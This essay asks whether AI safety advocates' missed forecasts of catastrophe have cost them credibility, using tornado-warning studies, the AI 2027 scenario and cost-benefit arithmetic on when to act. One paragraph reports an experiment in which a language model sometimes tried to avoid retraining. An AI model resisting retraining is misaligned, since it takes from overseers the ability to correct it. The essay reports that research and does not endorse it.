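A reasonable listener should lose some trust after a failed warning, and more if the warning was confident. Suppose you can't tell whether a forecaster is a good judge, whose warnings come true half the time, or an alarmist, whose warnings come true one time in twenty. If you think the two are equally likely, the next warning has a 27.5 per cent chance of being true. If it fails, the chance that the forecaster is a good judge drops to 34 per cent, and the chance that the following warning is true drops to about 21 per cent. The forecaster has lost credibility, but a 21 per cent chance of disaster would still be worth acting on. A forecaster who gives only a one-in-ten chance,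 as Karnofsky did, loses almost no credibility when the event doesn't happen.

### The failed warnings

In early 2025 a writer sympathetic to the AI safety community looked for examples of its failed warnings. Several published accusations of false alarms cited no examples. The writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and judged that none of the replies qualified. This was a weak test, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the writer's followers shared the writer's views.

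Critics often pointed to proposals for regulation instead. In 2023 the non-profit The Future Society had proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, arguing that such models could threaten humanity if seriously misaligned. Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download, had already been trained with more operations than that and had caused no disaster. The writer thought the threshold was a mistake but not a failed prediction, since people can want precautions against a danger they consider unlikely.

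The best-known warnings of 2023 haven't proved false either. Neither the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development nor the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk gave a date for a catastrophe. Hinton predicted that AI smarter than people would arrive in five to twenty years, so nobody can declare him wrong before 2043.

But the search missed at least one good example, Musk's 2014 warning, whose ten years had run out shortly before the writer started looking. Nobody brought it up, perhaps because his comment had vanished so quickly. Yudkowsky's early fear of nanotechnology is another example, though it wasn't about AI. So there were specific warnings that failed, but only a few.

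Many of the other failed dates came from enthusiasts. Goertzel hoped for a "positive singularity" by 2016, and the young Yudkowsky wanted to bring one about by 2010. Their record is a reason to distrust early dates for AI, but their predictions weren't false alarms, because they were looking forward to AI's arrival.

Some critics make a broader claim about technology. On Roose's panel, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. The writer found no sign of this. Victorian doctors did worry that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded that lighting companies bury their overhead wires after a series of fatal accidents, but these were fears of local harm. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it would create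 a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists quickly explained why it wouldn't. AI researchers have no similar consensus that fears of an AI catastrophe are unfounded, and some of the most eminent share them.

The Y2K bug is a more useful comparison because it shows how a successful warning can look like a false alarm. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that they would fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers spent more than a decade fixing them, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. AI safety advocates could likewise lose credibility even over dangers they had helped to avert.

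### Who noticed

Of the past alarms, critics most readily cite OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, although OpenAI was worried about fake news and spam, not the end of the world. Yudkowsky's early predicted dates had a much smaller audience. They drew wide attention in 2022 mainly because Garfinkel, who worked in the same field, brought them up again.

Many outsiders had reasons for doubt that did not depend on a failed forecast. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes Toner's 2024 testimony to the US Congress that people in policy circles often treated talk of AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy". It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who divided the pessimists into naive ideologues and opportunists who would profit from regulation.

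Fisher and Severini add that most people understand little about how AI works and rely on cues from prominent figures. This helps explain why, less than two weeks after Hinton and many other researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the world must take such warnings seriously. He would hardly have done so if 25 years of missed dates had destroyed the public's trust. It probably helped that the messengers were new. Hinton had until recently expected AI smarter than people to take decades, so he had no earlier false alarm on his record.

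One researcher worried at the time that the campaign had been "too successful too soon". He thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away, and imagined people in 2028 laughing at the panic of 2023 as they laugh at *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that many remember as a failed prophecy of collapse. He feared that politicians who had risked their reputations by speaking up would be reluctant to do it again when the danger became acute. He wanted advocates to say that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might well be decades away.

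Some readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would look back on 2023 as foolish. Another reader thought these advances would cause the problem, because people would enjoy useful products that seemed harmless and decide the doomsayers had been wrong. The first group has been right about the technology so far, as METR's tests show.

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether a failed AI forecast makes people trust the next one less. In Pew Research Center's polls, 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2022, 52 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. Concern rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, which suggests that the public hasn't stopped listening to warnings. But people can worry about their jobs or their children's homework without believing anyone's forecast of AGI. The best measurements of how false alarms affect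 trust come from other kinds of warning, above all tornado warnings.

### Evidence from tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the area and period the warning covers. The share varies by area, so researchers can check whether people in areas with more false alarms suffer more harm.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences between them. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), they estimated 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. They did not observe what people did when the siren sounded, so they could only infer that false alarms had led people to stop taking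 shelter.

Two later surveys asked people what they had done and got opposite results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households soon after a storm or warning in their county for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed people online in the Southeast, where tornadoes kill the most Americans, for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019).

| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
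|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 804 households, after 17 weather events | 4,162 adults |
| When | Within about a month of each event, 2008–2010 | Summer 2016, about past warnings |
| Where false alarms were more common | People were less likely to act | No significant difference |
| Where people *believed* false alarms were more common | No significant difference | People were slightly more likely to act |

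Trainor and colleagues estimated that when a county's false-alarm share is ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household takes any protective action are about 18 per cent lower, and the odds that it takes shelter rather than doing nothing are about 39 per cent lower. Their respondents had fresh memories, but only 11 per cent of the households they tried to survey took part, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result. Lim and colleagues had a much larger sample but relied on older memories.

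Both teams found that people greatly underestimated how many warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds of Trainor and colleagues' respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at one or two on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. In the 2016 surveys, people guessed on average that 39 per cent of warnings were false, when the true figure for their counties was nearly 90 per cent. If false alarms do change behaviour, the effect does not seem to depend on people knowing how many there have been.

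After a hypothetical false alarm, 44 per cent of Lim and colleagues' respondents expected to be more critical of future warnings, but 58 per cent expected to be *more* likely to listen and follow directions. Respondents reported feeling relieved and grateful, and no angrier than during the warning itself. Because the case was hypothetical, they may have overestimated how sensibly they would behave.

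False alarms might make people less likely to respond to later warnings by reducing their trust in the forecaster. In a large regional survey reported in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a future warning. Missed tornadoes also damaged trust, so forecasters can't protect their credibility just by withholding warnings.

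Research on other hazards gives less support to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Trainor and colleagues note that most earlier studies, including work on hurricanes and floods, found little or no effect from false alarms, and that people who had experienced one were not significantly less likely to evacuate in a later disaster. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers have rarely checked whether people who don't take shelter are complacent. Similarly, a government may ignore a warning about AI for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's record.

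*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment that controlled the number of false alarms. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, and a computer's advice to salt was sometimes a false alarm. They followed and trusted the advice less when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The researchers called the effect moderate. Reducing false alarms slightly below the usual level made no significant difference.

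The studies suggest that frequent false alarms probably do some harm, but much less than in the fable, where the villagers stop coming altogether. Simmons and Sutter also found that tornado warnings reduce deaths overall, even though most of the warnings are false.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less often, but then they miss more storms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes forecasters doing this and quotes Simmons in favour of fewer false alarms. In 2009, however, Simmons and Sutter had calculated that the benefits and harms roughly cancelled out, so the Weather Service couldn't save lives by issuing either more or fewer warnings.

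### How far the comparison carries

Several differences suggest that false alarms about AI should damage credibility more than false tornado warnings do. A family that takes shelter loses perhaps half an hour, but a government that halts an industry, or a student who gives up a career, loses far more and has better reason to demand accuracy. Tornado forecasters are right about one time in four, and everyone can see the wreckage, while people who warn of an AI catastrophe have no past catastrophe to point to. Unlike tornadoes, AI also makes money for companies and investors, who have good reason to remind the public of every failed warning.

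Other differences suggest that false alarms about AI may damage credibility less than false tornado warnings do. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys had averaged about a dozen tornado warnings in five years, all from one agency. Warnings about AI come at longer intervals and from different people, so a listener may never connect Musk's in 2014 with Hinton's in 2023. The public can also watch AI improve between warnings, and if it keeps improving, people may take the next warning seriously even though the last one was early.

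Warnings that come very early can also seem false before the event is due. Simmons and Sutter found that tornado warnings saved the most lives when they came 10 to 15 minutes ahead, and that much longer notice was associated with more deaths, possibly because people took the warning for a false alarm when nothing happened soon. Similarly, critics were accusing Hinton of crying wolf within two years of his warning about AI, though even his earliest date had been five years away.

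The Weather Service can also correct its own mistakes by changing the threshold at which it issues a warning. Nobody has that control over a loose community, so when a celebrity predicts a year and is wrong, more careful forecasters may lose credibility too. The tornado studies are therefore a reason to take the crying-wolf argument seriously, but they don't show how much trust people would lose after a failed AI forecast.

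### "AI 2027" as a test

The clearest test, still under way, is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research during 2027, and superhuman AI soon follows. In one ending AI wipes out humanity, and in the other people slow down in time to keep control. The scenario reached far beyond the usual audience for AI forecasts, and Vice-President J. D. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

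Kokotajlo says he and his co-authors already had timelines longer than 2027 when they published AI 2027. In November 2025 he said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and he now told people "around 2030", with lots of uncertainty. During 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again.

Forecasters should revise their dates as evidence comes in, but AI 2027 will keep the year in its title however often its forecasts change. To someone who knows only the title, a later date will look like a preacher postponing doomsday after the first date has passed.

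Readers have already disagreed about what the scenario claims. Matteo Wong's Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) correctly called it hypothetical. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reads it as asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within ten years. El Louadi attributes the same claim to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although they are far more certain about what superintelligence would do than about when it will arrive. If an academic can mistake a scenario with two endings for a near-certain prediction, someone who has read only a headline could easily do so too.

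Some advocates left less room for misunderstanding. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Wong in August 2025 that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over", a forecast that can be checked in August 2027. Soares told Wong that there was no time left to develop adequate safeguards. That warning is at least as alarming, but it includes no date by which it could be proved wrong.

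By December 2025 some advocates feared a backlash if the early dates were missed. That month MIT Technology Review published interviews with people who were still worried, including Hinton, Bengio, Toner, Russell and Kokotajlo. The article began by calling it "a weird time to be an AI doomer". As Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* explains, the magazine had commissioned the piece for a package of stories on "Hype Correction", an awkward place for people who wanted readers to take the danger more seriously.

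Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that early warnings did harm because people believed them too readily. In his view, talk of imminent AGI gave AI companies more power than they deserved, drowned out calmer predictions, and eventually led the government to try to seize the technology. He had written in the summer of 2025 that timelines of two or three years didn't "pass the sniff test", but he also thinks that even ten or twenty years would be little time to prepare.

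If 2027 ends without anything like the scenario, that won't refute authors who mostly expected it later. But critics will have a famous, dated warning that didn't come true, which they struggled to produce in early 2025. If they can also show that officials or voters have become less willing to listen, the crying-wolf argument will be much better supported than it is now.

### Confident or careful

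Forecasters who never name a date avoid this risk but face a different complaint. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the AI safety community has no standard argument or central text for a critic to answer. They have an interest in the matter, since they run Mechanize, a company whose work their critics say will destroy the world. But the complaint is fair against anyone who predicts disaster and won't say what would show the prediction was wrong. Forecasters who do name dates will eventually miss some, so the best approach is to give a probability for each date. Others can then check the forecasts without treating every miss as a disgrace.

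Advocates who prefer confident language have two main reasons. First, they think politicians rarely act urgently on a message full of qualifications. They believe careful wording mostly protects a speaker's reputation with technical experts, and that the public and regulators matter more. Second, they think many people hear a 10 per cent chance of extinction as permission to go ahead. One advocate who put the chance of doom at about 90 per cent preferred to say so. He accepted that people would accuse him of crying wolf if humanity survived, though he pointed out that things with a one-in-ten chance happen quite often.

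That is a good defence of someone who really believes 90 per cent, but not of someone who has more doubts and still sounds certain. Experiments also suggest that false certainty may not even work. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) had students play a hundred rounds of a simple game. In each round they could pay a fee to avoid the risk of losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied but averaged 50 per cent. When the fee was 75 tokens, it was worth paying only if the chance of a loss was above 75 per cent, so it was usually better to take the risk.

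Some players saw the probability of a loss for the round, others got flat advice to pay or take the risk, and others got both. Flat advice was better at keeping players to their usual course, but probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it when they should. The reason seems to be the cry-wolf effect. If the chance of a loss is 80 per cent, a player should pay, but one time in five the loss won't happen. The advice then looks wrong to a player who was only told to pay, while a player who was told "80 per cent" expected that outcome now and then. Players who got both did nearly as well as the better group in each situation. Explaining how the advice was worked out did not work as well as giving the probability.

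LeClerc and Joslyn's participants followed advice more often and made better decisions when the weather forecast included a probability. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people trusted warnings with probabilities more than standard ones and better understood how likely a tornado was.

In the experiments, probabilities helped most when the advice asked people to depart from their usual course, as warnings about AI do. An advocate could therefore pair a careful estimate with firm advice, saying that there is perhaps a one-in-four chance of dangerous AI by 2030 and that governments should start preparing now. But the experiments can't settle whether this would work for AI, because the students got correct probabilities and saw the outcome within seconds. Nobody knows the true probability for AI,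 and listeners may have to wait decades to find out who was right.

Advocates also can't control how others repeat their claims. In late 2024 researchers reported that a language model had sometimes tried to avoid retraining in an experiment. One of the researchers complained that a popular Twitter account had made it sound as though they had caught the model trying to escape outside an experiment. A reader who compared the tweet with the report thought it was a fair summary, since any short version leaves out context. That is a reason to put the uncertainty in the headline, where it is harder to cut.

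The writer who searched for failed warnings in 2025 also recommended stressing uncertainty and making fewer specific forecasts. Like Open Philanthropy's defenders, the writer thought people could plan for a short timeline without predicting one. But the writer said critics could fairly accuse the AI safety community of crying wolf if, by about 2035, nobody has built an AI capable of taking power from humanity.

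## When early urgency is worth its price

People who hurry can lose credibility, and they also give up whatever they would otherwise have done with their time and money. This second loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees what they would have done instead.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord lists plans that produce results only after years, such as finishing a PhD, writing a book, founding an organisation or a research field, and rising to a senior post in government. Quicker options achieve more than most of these plans over three years, but the slow plans can achieve far more over a decade or longer. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to start the field of "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what he meant by the term when they met. Hundreds of people now work in the field.

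Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared AGI might come too soon for it to matter. After it came out, he ruled out another book for the same reason, and he now thinks he gave that reason too much weight. A book takes about five years to go from a plan to real influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five. The risk would therefore reduce a new book's expected value by only about a fifth.

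His reasoning applies to any slow project. Suppose q is the chance that AI arrives before the project produces results, and that the project is worthless if that happens. Its expected value is then 1 − q times what it would be without that risk. It is still the better choice if, without the risk, it would do more than 1 ÷ (1 − q) times as much good as the quick alternative. That means more than 1.25 times as much if the chance is one in five, and more than twice as much if it is one in two. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose even half its value, and says that one with ten times the impact would easily make up for it.

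Most books and new organisations achieve little, though, and the people who start them can't tell beforehand which will do ten times as much good. Ord's own guess is more modest than his examples. He thinks that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

The cost of spending savings is easier to estimate. At a return of a few per cent a year above inflation, money doubles in two or three decades. Someone who lived on savings in 2018 to retrain for AI safety, as Andrew Critch advised, gave up about twice what they spent by the 2040s. That may be worthwhile if it led to a new career, but it is a lot to give up if it led only to a few frightened months.

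Some critics within effective altruism point out that money spent on AI safety might have gone to other causes, such as nuclear disarmament. They argue that a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI this decade isn't enough to decide which is the better use, because that also depends on how likely it is in later decades and how badly a nuclear war would damage the long-term future.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

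Some kinds of work lose much more value than others when people do them too early. Ord explained why in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), where he asked when an hour of work against a threat to humanity's survival does the most good.

His argument for waiting is that we are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may learn that the danger lay in another kind, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. People who work closer in time to the danger know more about it and have better tools.

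Four considerations favour starting early:

- **Changing course.** If a group is putting its effort into the wrong thing, it gains more by finding out sooner.
- **Improving oneself.** A degree, a better-run organisation or political influence is worth more to someone who has longer to use it.
- **Growth.** Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Steps that must follow one another.** A builder can't start the tenth floor before finishing the ninth, and some research may be similar. Ord was least sure of this one, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

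He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on choosing a direction and building up people, money and influence, and doing more of the specialised research later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much. If both guesses were right, the best use of an hour in 2014 was a hundred times better than a poor one. But he hadn't measured either number, and he was relying on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away.

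He made exceptions for early research that would show whether the danger was real, persuade academics to take it seriously, or keep a young movement from becoming too abstract.

The advice has held up fairly well. In 2014 nobody could have designed safety measures for large language models, because the transformer was three years away. SIAI's community outlasted its plans to build an AI, and MIRI's search for a new foundation for AI failed. However, Paul Christiano and his colleagues did specific research in 2017 on training AI from human judgements, and within about five years companies were using it in their main products. They had worked with the neural networks of the day, which turned out to be similar enough to later systems for the method to carry over.

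Growth has also had effects that Ord's estimate of a hundred extra hours leaves out. People who became convinced that AI was important helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the same recruiting supplied both safety researchers and competitors. Ord did warn that a fast-growing movement might change its values.

### Preparing for an early date that probably won't come

In a postscript, Ord added another reason to do specialised research early, which he credited to his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. The argument is that each person's work counts for more if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have had time to help. Open Philanthropy's defenders later used the same argument.

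Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a calculation. He compared "soon", meaning within twenty years, with "later", meaning in the fifty years after that. The value of a little extra work on the first case, relative to the second, is the product of three ratios:

(chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of today's work if soon ÷ its relevance if later) × (total work done by others if later ÷ total if soon)

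The third ratio comes from Cotton-Barratt's assumption that, for problems of unknown difficulty, each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of a solution. The hundredth researcher then adds only a tenth as much to that chance as the tenth did.

He asked colleagues for estimates and used the medians, 0.22, 1.5 and 10. They multiply to 3.3, so by this estimate work on the early case was about three times as valuable as work on the later one, although his colleagues thought the later case was four to five times as likely.

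In his second model, he assumed that work done today attracts more work, and that this growth continues until someone needs the solution. This favours the later case, which leaves more time for growth. With the same probability estimates, and a median guess that people had already done three times as much work on the later problem, the ratio was 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which made work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

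Neither result is robust. Colleagues' estimates of the third ratio in the first model ranged from 1.4 to 30. The lowest estimate would make work on the later case about twice as valuable as work on the early case, while the highest would make work on the early case ten times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt cautiously concluded that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other, and that the early case was probably getting too little attention.

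Ord suspected that fear of embarrassment was partly to blame. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of coming soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that will very probably seem to have wasted them. Someone who chooses a slow project instead can be embarrassed too, because AI may overtake it just before it is finished. Ord says people who dread feeling like a "chump" pick the plan they would regret least, which may not be the plan that does the most good.

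The twenty years end in 2035, and AI by then no longer looks like a remote possibility, so Cotton-Barratt was probably right that the case where AI arrives early deserved more work in 2015. But the argument gets weaker as more people act on it, because each person's work has extra value only while few others are doing it. Ord thinks governments still prepare far too little for an early arrival, whereas people who already work on AI safety may have gone from hedging against one to betting on it.

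Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) raises further difficulties. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* attributes it to Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor. They compare 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. A later date gives the safety community time to grow and researchers time to understand the problem better. Effective altruism has grown by roughly 10 to 25 per cent a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large.

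MacAskill and Taylor also estimate that a future in which people keep control of AI would be 30 to 50 per cent better if the change came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a handful of people are more likely to seize power if it comes early. A researcher who could lower the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good.

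Forethought thinks experienced researchers and officials who can start immediately may well manage this. Big funders probably can't, since even tens of billions of dollars won't produce many trained researchers by the end of 2027. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and has limited confidence in the figures, but the difference between workers and funders doesn't depend much on them. That difference also contrasts with what happened in 2017, when Open Philanthropy paid $30 million to be close to OpenAI in case AI came early, while some students wondered whether they had time for a PhD.

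Funders who wait risk losing the money before they spend it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which argued for spending more straight away, estimated that effective altruist funding had grown by 37 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021. It named the FTX Foundation as one of the crucial funders. The foundation's money came from a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022.

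Delaney suggests that even people who agree on the forecast should divide the work, with those already inside AI companies and governments concentrating on very early dates and school pupils on later ones. Ord makes the same point with a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. It would be a mistake to prepare for only one date. The town needs an evacuation plan now, and it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava.

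Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast shows how serious that mistake could be. Ord reads it as giving transformative AI a 28 per cent chance of arriving during the current US presidential term and a 35 per cent chance during the next. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it was the most likely period, would have the wrong plan about two times in three.

One researcher who replied to Ord still thought most people should focus on short timelines, because that work usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work meant for later dates is in practice less useful if AI comes sooner. This is plausible for experiments on existing models, but less so for deals with companies or politicians who are powerful today, since others may hold that power in 2035.

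### A worked example

We can compare the two errors with a little arithmetic. Let p be the chance that dangerous AI arrives soon. If people take urgent action and it doesn't arrive, they waste an amount C. If it arrives and they are unprepared, they lose a larger amount L. Urgent action would have averted a share of that loss, e, after allowing for the cost of acting. Acting is the better choice when

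p × eL > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (C + eL).

Suppose C is 1 and L is 20. If the action averts the whole loss (e = 1), it is worth taking when p is above 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8 per cent. If it averts only a tenth of the loss (e = 0.1), p must be above 1 ÷ 3, or 33 per cent.

Meteorologists decide when to issue warnings in much the same way. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, changed the usual calculation to account for people obeying warnings less often when more of them are false. To add a simple version of this, suppose a false alarm makes people respond 20 per cent less to the next alarm, which has a 50 per cent chance of being real. Each false alarm then does an extra 0.2 × 0.5 × eL of harm. When e = 1, this adds 2 to the harm from wasted urgency, and the threshold rises to 3 ÷ 23, or 13 per cent. When e = 0.1, it adds 0.2, and the threshold rises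 to 1.2 ÷ 3.2, or 37.5 per cent.

The lost credibility raises the threshold by about eight percentage points in the first case and four in the second. The threshold differs by 24 points or more between a fully effective action and a weak one. With these numbers, people deciding whether to act should worry more about whether the action would work than about looking foolish. The 20 per cent penalty may be too large for one false alarm, since nine extra false alarms had only a moderate effect in the road-salting experiment, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

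All these numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the conclusion:

| Assumptions | Threshold if the action averts the whole loss | Threshold if it averts a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 20, no damage to credibility | 4.8% | 33% |
| Loss of 20, later response falls by 20% | 13% | 37.5% |
| Loss of 20, later response falls by 90% | 33% | 49% |
| Loss of 1,000, no damage to credibility | 0.1% | 1% |
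| Loss of 1,000, later response falls by 20% | 9.2% | 9.9% |

If one false alarm makes people ignore nearly all later ones, even a fully effective action is worth taking only if the chance of early AI is at least 33 per cent. The threshold is the same for a weak action that doesn't harm credibility.

Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may set the loss, L, at 1,000 or far more, and the money wasted on a false alarm then hardly matters. But a false alarm could also weaken the response to the next alarm and let the same loss happen later, so the harm from lost credibility grows with L. However large L is, the threshold never falls below 9 per cent. People who think extinction is at stake therefore have more reason than others to protect their credibility, though they sometimes argue that the stakes excuse a little exaggeration.

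The example also assumes that the later response would be as useful as the early one. If Ord is right about nearsightedness, it may be much more useful. Suppose early action would avert a tenth of the loss and later action would avert all of it. A false alarm now would then put a much more valuable later response at risk, and with L at 20 the threshold for early action rises from 33 to 60 per cent. A loud early campaign with little practical effect is the worst choice here, because it uses up trust that people will need when they know what to do.

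Someone who prepares without a public alarm avoids most of this damage to credibility. At Karnofsky's one-in-ten estimate, with L at 20 and no loss of credibility, preparation is worthwhile if it averts at least 45 per cent of the loss. With the 20 per cent credibility penalty for a failed warning, no action passes the test at that estimate, however effective it is. So the same estimate can justify training researchers but not telling the public that disaster is near. A warning that gives the probability as one in ten should damage credibility much less than a confident one, so it may pass.

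No probability of early AI can justify an action that makes things worse. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky claimed that a funder who expects AI to arrive late, but pays for some papers just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. His example was a group of self-described superforecasters who, by his account, gave AI a 1 per cent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. That forecast was badly wrong, but it doesn't show that a whole field's research did harm. Critics similarly say that founding OpenAI did more harm than good, and a better forecast wouldn't rebut that criticism.

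### The cases side by side

| Case | Belief | Date | Action | Forecast in late 2026 | Action in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's plan, 2000 | Nanotechnology will bring ruin unless superhuman AI comes first | Target of 2010 | Founded SIAI to build AI quickly | Wrong | Dangerous if it had worked; left an institute |
| SIAI, 2003–2013 | Careless rivals will build a deadly AI | None fixed | Planned to build a safe one first, and recruited | Nothing to score | No AI, but a lasting community |
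| Legg, 2009–2010 | AGI is fairly near | Most likely 2025, 90% range 2018–2036 | Co-founded DeepMind | Open | Well timed; people dispute its effect on safety |
| Musk, 2014–2015 | Serious danger is close | 2019, or 2024 at the latest | Gave $10 million for research | Wrong | Cheap, and useful at any date |
| OpenAI's founders, 2015 | Someone will build AGI, and it shouldn't be Google | None fixed | Started a rival laboratory | Nothing to score | Made the race more expensive; people dispute its effect on safety |
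| Open Philanthropy, 2016–2020 | Transformative AI might come early | At least 10% by 2036 | Paid for research, students and a seat on OpenAI's board | Open | Supported a growing field; little visible effect on OpenAI |
| The timelines scare, 2017–2018 | Existing methods may lead to AGI | About 2022 for some, 2027–2037 for others | Some people left jobs to retrain | First date wrong, second open | Well timed, but nobody counted the results |
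| MIRI, 2017–2020 | AGI may come somewhat sooner than it had thought | None fixed | Secretly looked for a new foundation for AI | Has held up | Largely failed |
| OpenAI and GPT-2, 2019 | People will mass-produce fake text | Soon after release | Held the full model back for nine months | Little misuse seen that year | Reasonable, but badly publicised |
| The sceptics, 2015–2022 | Human-level AI is decades away or more | Often about 2060 | Left preparation for later | Open, but too slow on language and code | Too few trained people and public bodies |

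The accuracy of a forecast is a poor guide to whether the action based on it was good. Musk's date was wrong, but the research he paid for was worth having. MIRI's cautious view of timelines has held up, but its main project failed. Legg made one of the best forecasts of his time, and people still argue about whether he should have acted on it as he did.

A better guide is whether the action would be useful whenever AI arrives. Research grants, trained students and a new skill keep most of their value if AI comes ten years later than expected. People who changed their minds could also stop the funding or return to their old jobs. Starting a new AI laboratory is much harder to undo, because the company keeps hiring and competing even after a founder leaves, as Musk did.

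An action is reversible only if its effects can be undone, and being able to withdraw from it isn't enough. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI looked easy to reverse because the funder could end its support after three years and give up its board seat. But it couldn't take back the help it had already given OpenAI.

MIRI's closed research is a different kind of exception. MIRI could stop the project and did. The work also didn't depend on a short timeline to be useful. A new foundation for AI would have needed a long one, so MIRI had chosen a slow project while in a hurry. Nobody outside MIRI can tell whether secrecy contributed to the failure.

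So the record gives only moderate support for acting openly. Openness can also backfire, as it did when OpenAI announced its fears about GPT-2 and became a standard example of crying wolf. One of Jessica Taylor's readers suggested a compromise that seems safest, which is to publish probabilities but not dangerous technical ideas. Open Philanthropy came close to this when it published Karnofsky's estimate and later Cotra's report.

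In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the contributor who had worked at CHAI offered a similar rule for acting on weak evidence. People should look for actions that don't depend on what they are unsure about, and avoid any that would do serious harm if a nearby possibility turned out to be true. The contributor added that following this rule can still mean giving up a lot of value, and that people then have to use the best information they have.

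An evacuation plan is useless if the volcano stays quiet, so a town that paid only for measures useful at every date would never write one. But a plan costs little, so it can be worth writing even when an eruption is unlikely. In the worked example, a measure that averts a tenth of the loss and costs 0.1 instead of 1 becomes worth taking at a probability of 4.8 per cent, the same threshold as for the fully effective action. A plan for halting a dangerous training run next year could be worth making for the same reason.

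These patterns come from ten cases that are far from independent. Yudkowsky was involved in three and OpenAI in at least three. It is also easier to see that an action was useful at any date once the early date has passed.

The sceptics are the hardest case for a rule that favours reversible actions. They put off years of preparation that nobody can get back, even though waiting looks like the most reversible choice because someone who waits can start work at any time.
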